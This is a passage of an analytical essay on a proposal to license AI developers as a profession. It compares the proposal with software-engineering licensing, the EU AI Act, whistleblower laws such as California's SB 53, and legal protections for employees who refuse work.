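Gogoll and colleagues also give developers a narrower responsibility. In their example of a robot that cares for elderly people, management decides whether to build it, and the engineers decide how to build it and might, for instance, make its camera blur images of patients. An engineer who notices that management has overlooked a serious issue has a duty to raise it, but the decision to build remains with management. The licence would give developers a say in that decision, since enough refusals would stop the project. Whether this is an advantage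 depends on how much one trusts the profession's judgement compared with that of companies and elected governments.

### Who would need a licence?

In a handbook chapter that Strümke and colleagues discuss, the law scholar Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt doubted that AI development was ready to be one profession. They described "a perfect definitional storm", because "AI", "profession" and "professional ethics" had no settled meanings. Many people who work on AI systems also already belong to another profession with its own rules. A doctor who helps to design a diagnostic tool, for example, might have to answer to two regulators. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance* (2019), Gasser and Schmitt expected professional norms to play only a "limited role", though they hoped that norms developed within the field might contribute to other ways of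 holding AI to account.

Strümke and colleagues accept these difficulties and reply that they are what has to change. They argue that no solution will be stable as long as a company can claim that its employees are not AI developers. This explains why a definition is necessary, but they do not supply one, and they describe the wider discussion of AI as a profession as outside the paper's scope. The omission is serious because their proposal would make unlicensed work illegal.

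An AI professional could be defined as any individual "who develops AI systems in the course of business", a definition from an article in the Law Society's *Gazette* that CLEAR's *Opinion article* summarises. A company could not escape this definition by changing job titles. But the definition could cover a very wide range of people, including an office worker who asks an AI agent to build a tool for sorting job applications.

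Gasser and Schmitt also speculated that a crisis might create the profession, as crises had helped to create modern medical ethics. Strümke and colleagues urge societies to act before one happens. That would be preferable, but in their own history of medicine, the declarations and codes grew stricter after wartime atrocities and Tuskegee, which suggests that Gasser and Schmitt may be right that crises usually bring about such changes.

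### Ethicists and ethics training

McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, propose instead that ethicists work with the developers of medical AI from the planning stage onwards, ideally as members of the team. They had published an earlier version of the idea in 2020, and Strümke and colleagues replied that an ethicist employed by the same company as the developers could lose their job too.

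This is a good objection to relying on an ethicist on the company's staff. McLennan and colleagues acknowledge "extreme power differentials", cite Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as an example, and expect that some form of enforcement will sometimes be necessary. The objection is weaker against another arrangement they describe, in which an ethicist employed elsewhere regularly joins the team's meetings, because a company could stop inviting a university ethicist but could not end that person's career. Gogoll and colleagues raise the more practical objection that an ethicist for every team would cost too much, and that probably too few ethicists understand software.

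Strümke and colleagues also claim that developers who understood and followed the code would not need formal training in ethical methods, just as doctors do not. The comparison is misleading, because ethics is part of a doctor's education. Mittelstadt notes that the main framework of medical ethics, which rests on four general principles, has become established in the training of medical students and practitioners.

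A more modest version of the claim makes sense. Most doctors are not moral philosophers, and McLennan and colleagues agree that it is unrealistic to expect every developer to become an expert in ethics. But someone who applies a general code to a new system still has to recognise the problem and weigh conflicting values, and Gogoll and colleagues describe this as a skill that people have to learn and practise. In *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025) write that existing codes in computing are often ignored, and suggest that developers' lack of education may be one reason, along with competitive pressure. Strümke and colleagues come close to conceding the point when they discuss related work, where they count broad education about ethical issues among the benefits of a profession.

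## How has the paper been cited, and has its proposal been taken up?

Nobody appears to have published a sustained reply to the paper, either defending or attacking the licence. The responses that are easiest to trace mostly repeat the abstract. The Living Library, an online research digest, reprinted the preprint's abstract, and a resource collection on AI and disability lists the published article.

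Angshuman Kaushik, a researcher in AI policy, summarised the argument of Strümke and colleagues for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in January 2022. He agrees with it, and adds in a short comment that developers have families to support, which makes dissent riskier. He also says that companies have already dismissed developers for pointing out harm, though he names no cases. He considers the paper's proposals plausible and raises no objection to the licence.

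In Kaushik's retelling of the hiring example, the developer notices the problem after the company has deployed the tool, whereas in the paper the product has only "reached a certain stage". A developer can refuse to finish a tool before its release, but afterwards can only report the fault or refuse to maintain the system. Strümke and colleagues are mostly concerned with refusal, but legislators have since written laws for employees who work on AI that mostly cover reporting.

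Some later work on the same subject does not cite the paper, including Heuser and colleagues' discussion of professional codes and "Hippocratic Oaths" for AI developers. They offer a different explanation, suggesting that codes fail because developers may not recognise that they have ethical choices to make.

### Licences for people and licences for companies

No country appears to license AI developers in the way the paper proposed. Licensing did become a prominent idea in AI policy, but in a different form. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke licences. Under that plan the company would hold the licence. The plan might stop a dangerous project, but an engineer who refused to work on a licensed one would be as easy to replace as before.

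Software engineering is a closer precedent. Strümke and colleagues cite the computer ethicist Bernd Stahl's observation that professionalism was a major theme of computer ethics in the 1980s and is less visible in AI ethics. They do not mention the attempt by American states to license software engineers, which began in Texas in 1998. The ACM opposed licensing the following year because it thought the field was not ready and a licence would not make software more reliable. The state licensing boards introduced a national examination in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

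Few software engineers had any reason to sit the examination, since many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. An AI licence with the same exemption would not cover most of the people Strümke and colleagues want to protect. The Texas experience is therefore weak evidence about what a compulsory licence would do, though it is better evidence that hardly anyone seeks a licence when they can do the same work without it.

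BCS, the British computer society, came closest to endorsing the paper's idea. In a 2024 report on AI and professional standards, it recommended that everyone in a high-stakes technology role, particularly in AI, be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence and ethics. BCS already keeps a register of Chartered IT Professionals, who must follow its code of conduct. But registration is voluntary, and someone BCS expels can keep building AI systems.

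Other bodies offer certificates. The IEEE's CertifAIEd programme assesses AI products against ethical criteria and trains assessors. Since 2024 the International Association of Privacy Professionals has offered an examination in AI governance, mainly for people who oversee a company's use of AI. Neither is required to work as a developer. Strümke and colleagues point to LEED, a credential from the building industry, as a model of how professionals can keep their knowledge up to date, but architects can design buildings without it too.

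A certificate may make dismissal less harmful to a developer by helping them find another job, but it does little to stop the employer from replacing them with someone who doesn't have one.

### Who has duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, still a draft when the paper appeared, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places duties mainly on "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. In the hiring example, the company that builds the tool is the provider, and the firm that uses it to choose staff is the deployer. An individual can be a provider, such as by selling an AI system under their own name, but an employee who writes code for a company is not one.

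Hiring tools are still in the high-risk category. Their providers have to manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and enter the system in an EU database. The paper proposed registers of people rather than systems. A provider that neglects these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This is the kind of company-level rule that Strümke and colleagues expected companies to evade. The Act gives their worry some support, because the providers of most hiring tools check their own compliance, without an outside body. The result depends on what employees write in the technical records and on whether managers listen when employees report a fault. An employee who discovers that a tool discriminates can now tell the manager that releasing it could lead to a large fine, which is a stronger argument than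 an appeal to the company's ethical principles. The manager can still fire the employee, unless another law forbids it.

The Act does give one group, the people who oversee high-risk systems, some power to refuse. A firm that uses such a system has to assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it, and the provider has to design the system so that they can disregard its output or stop it. A recruiter might therefore have the authority to overrule a hiring tool, but the developer who built the tool has no comparable right to halt its release.

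The Act's duties for hiring tools were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late. Strümke and colleagues had argued that legislation is slower than the technology, and even the original date was more than five years after the Act's first draft.

### Protecting employees who report

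Legislators have mostly turned to whistleblower protection instead of a licence. Such laws forbid employers to punish employees for reporting danger or wrongdoing. Current and former staff of AI companies asked for similar protection in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously.

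One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI that spring and refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. His case fits the paper's account of the dilemma better than the Google dismissals do, because OpenAI's contract made keeping his shares depend on not criticising the company.

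The letter asked companies to stop using such agreements to silence criticism about risk, to set up anonymous channels to their boards and to regulators, and to tolerate public disclosure of confidential information about risks if other channels had failed. Its signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because "they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The letter has no legal force, and its requests do not help a developer who declines an assignment without giving a warning.

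California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026 and partly addresses the signatories' complaint about unregulated risks. It protects some employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects them when they report violations of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate, but not statements to the press. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

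The law also applies only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the biggest projects reach. Within those companies, it protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, so a discriminatory hiring tool is far outside the definition.

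European protection covers more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive applies to employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and the AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report to the company or directly to an authority, and under stricter conditions to the public. If the employer then dismisses them, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason.

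The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without openly breaking it, which addresses part of the concern raised in the paper about loopholes. But it applies only where a rule exists, so postponing the duties for hiring tools also postpones when employees can report breaches of them. The AI Act does not protect someone who reports on an autonomous weapon, because it kept the draft's military exemption.

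In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House of Representatives. Neither chamber had voted on it by the end of that year. The bill would cover employees and contractors across the industry, without SB 53's threshold for computing power. They could report violations of federal law, security failures that might let someone steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double the lost pay. As introduced, the bill protects giving information and helping with investigations, but not refusing to do the work.

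Reporting has an advantage over refusing because it can succeed without any colleague's cooperation. In the two-developer game, a developer who complies gets 10. Suppose one developer reports the system while the other keeps working on it. The developer who reports gains 4 if an authority stops the system, which happens with probability *p*, and loses 10 if the company dismisses them in spite of the law, which happens with probability *q*. The average payoff from reporting is then 10 − 10*q* + 4*p*, which is better than complying if *q* is below 0.4*p*. If the authority acts on half of such reports, the risk of dismissal has to be under 20%. Even good legal protection will therefore persuade few developers to report if regulators rarely act.

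### Protecting employees who refuse

Legislators can also protect refusal without creating a licensed profession. American law forbids nuclear industry employers to punish workers who refuse to take part in a practice that breaks nuclear safety law, if the workers have told the employer why the practice is illegal. Truck drivers have a broader right. They may refuse to drive a vehicle they reasonably believe is dangerous to themselves or the public, if they first asked the employer to fix it and the employer did not.

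AI developers in California already have a limited right of this kind under the state's general labour law, which forbids employers to punish anyone for refusing to take part in illegal activity. Since discrimination in hiring is illegal there, this could protect a developer who refused to finish the tool in the paper's example. But an appeal court held in 2019 that an employee who refuses has to show that the activity would have been illegal. An employee who reports an activity needs only a reasonable belief that it is illegal. A developer who refused would therefore have to judge a difficult legal question correctly before the tool had rejected any applicants.

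A professional code could go further than these laws by forbidding work that is legal but that the profession considers wrong, such as some kinds of surveillance. The licence would also bind the colleague who might take over the work. A law that protects refusal lets a developer refuse and keep the job, but the employer can still offer someone else the bonus for finishing the system.
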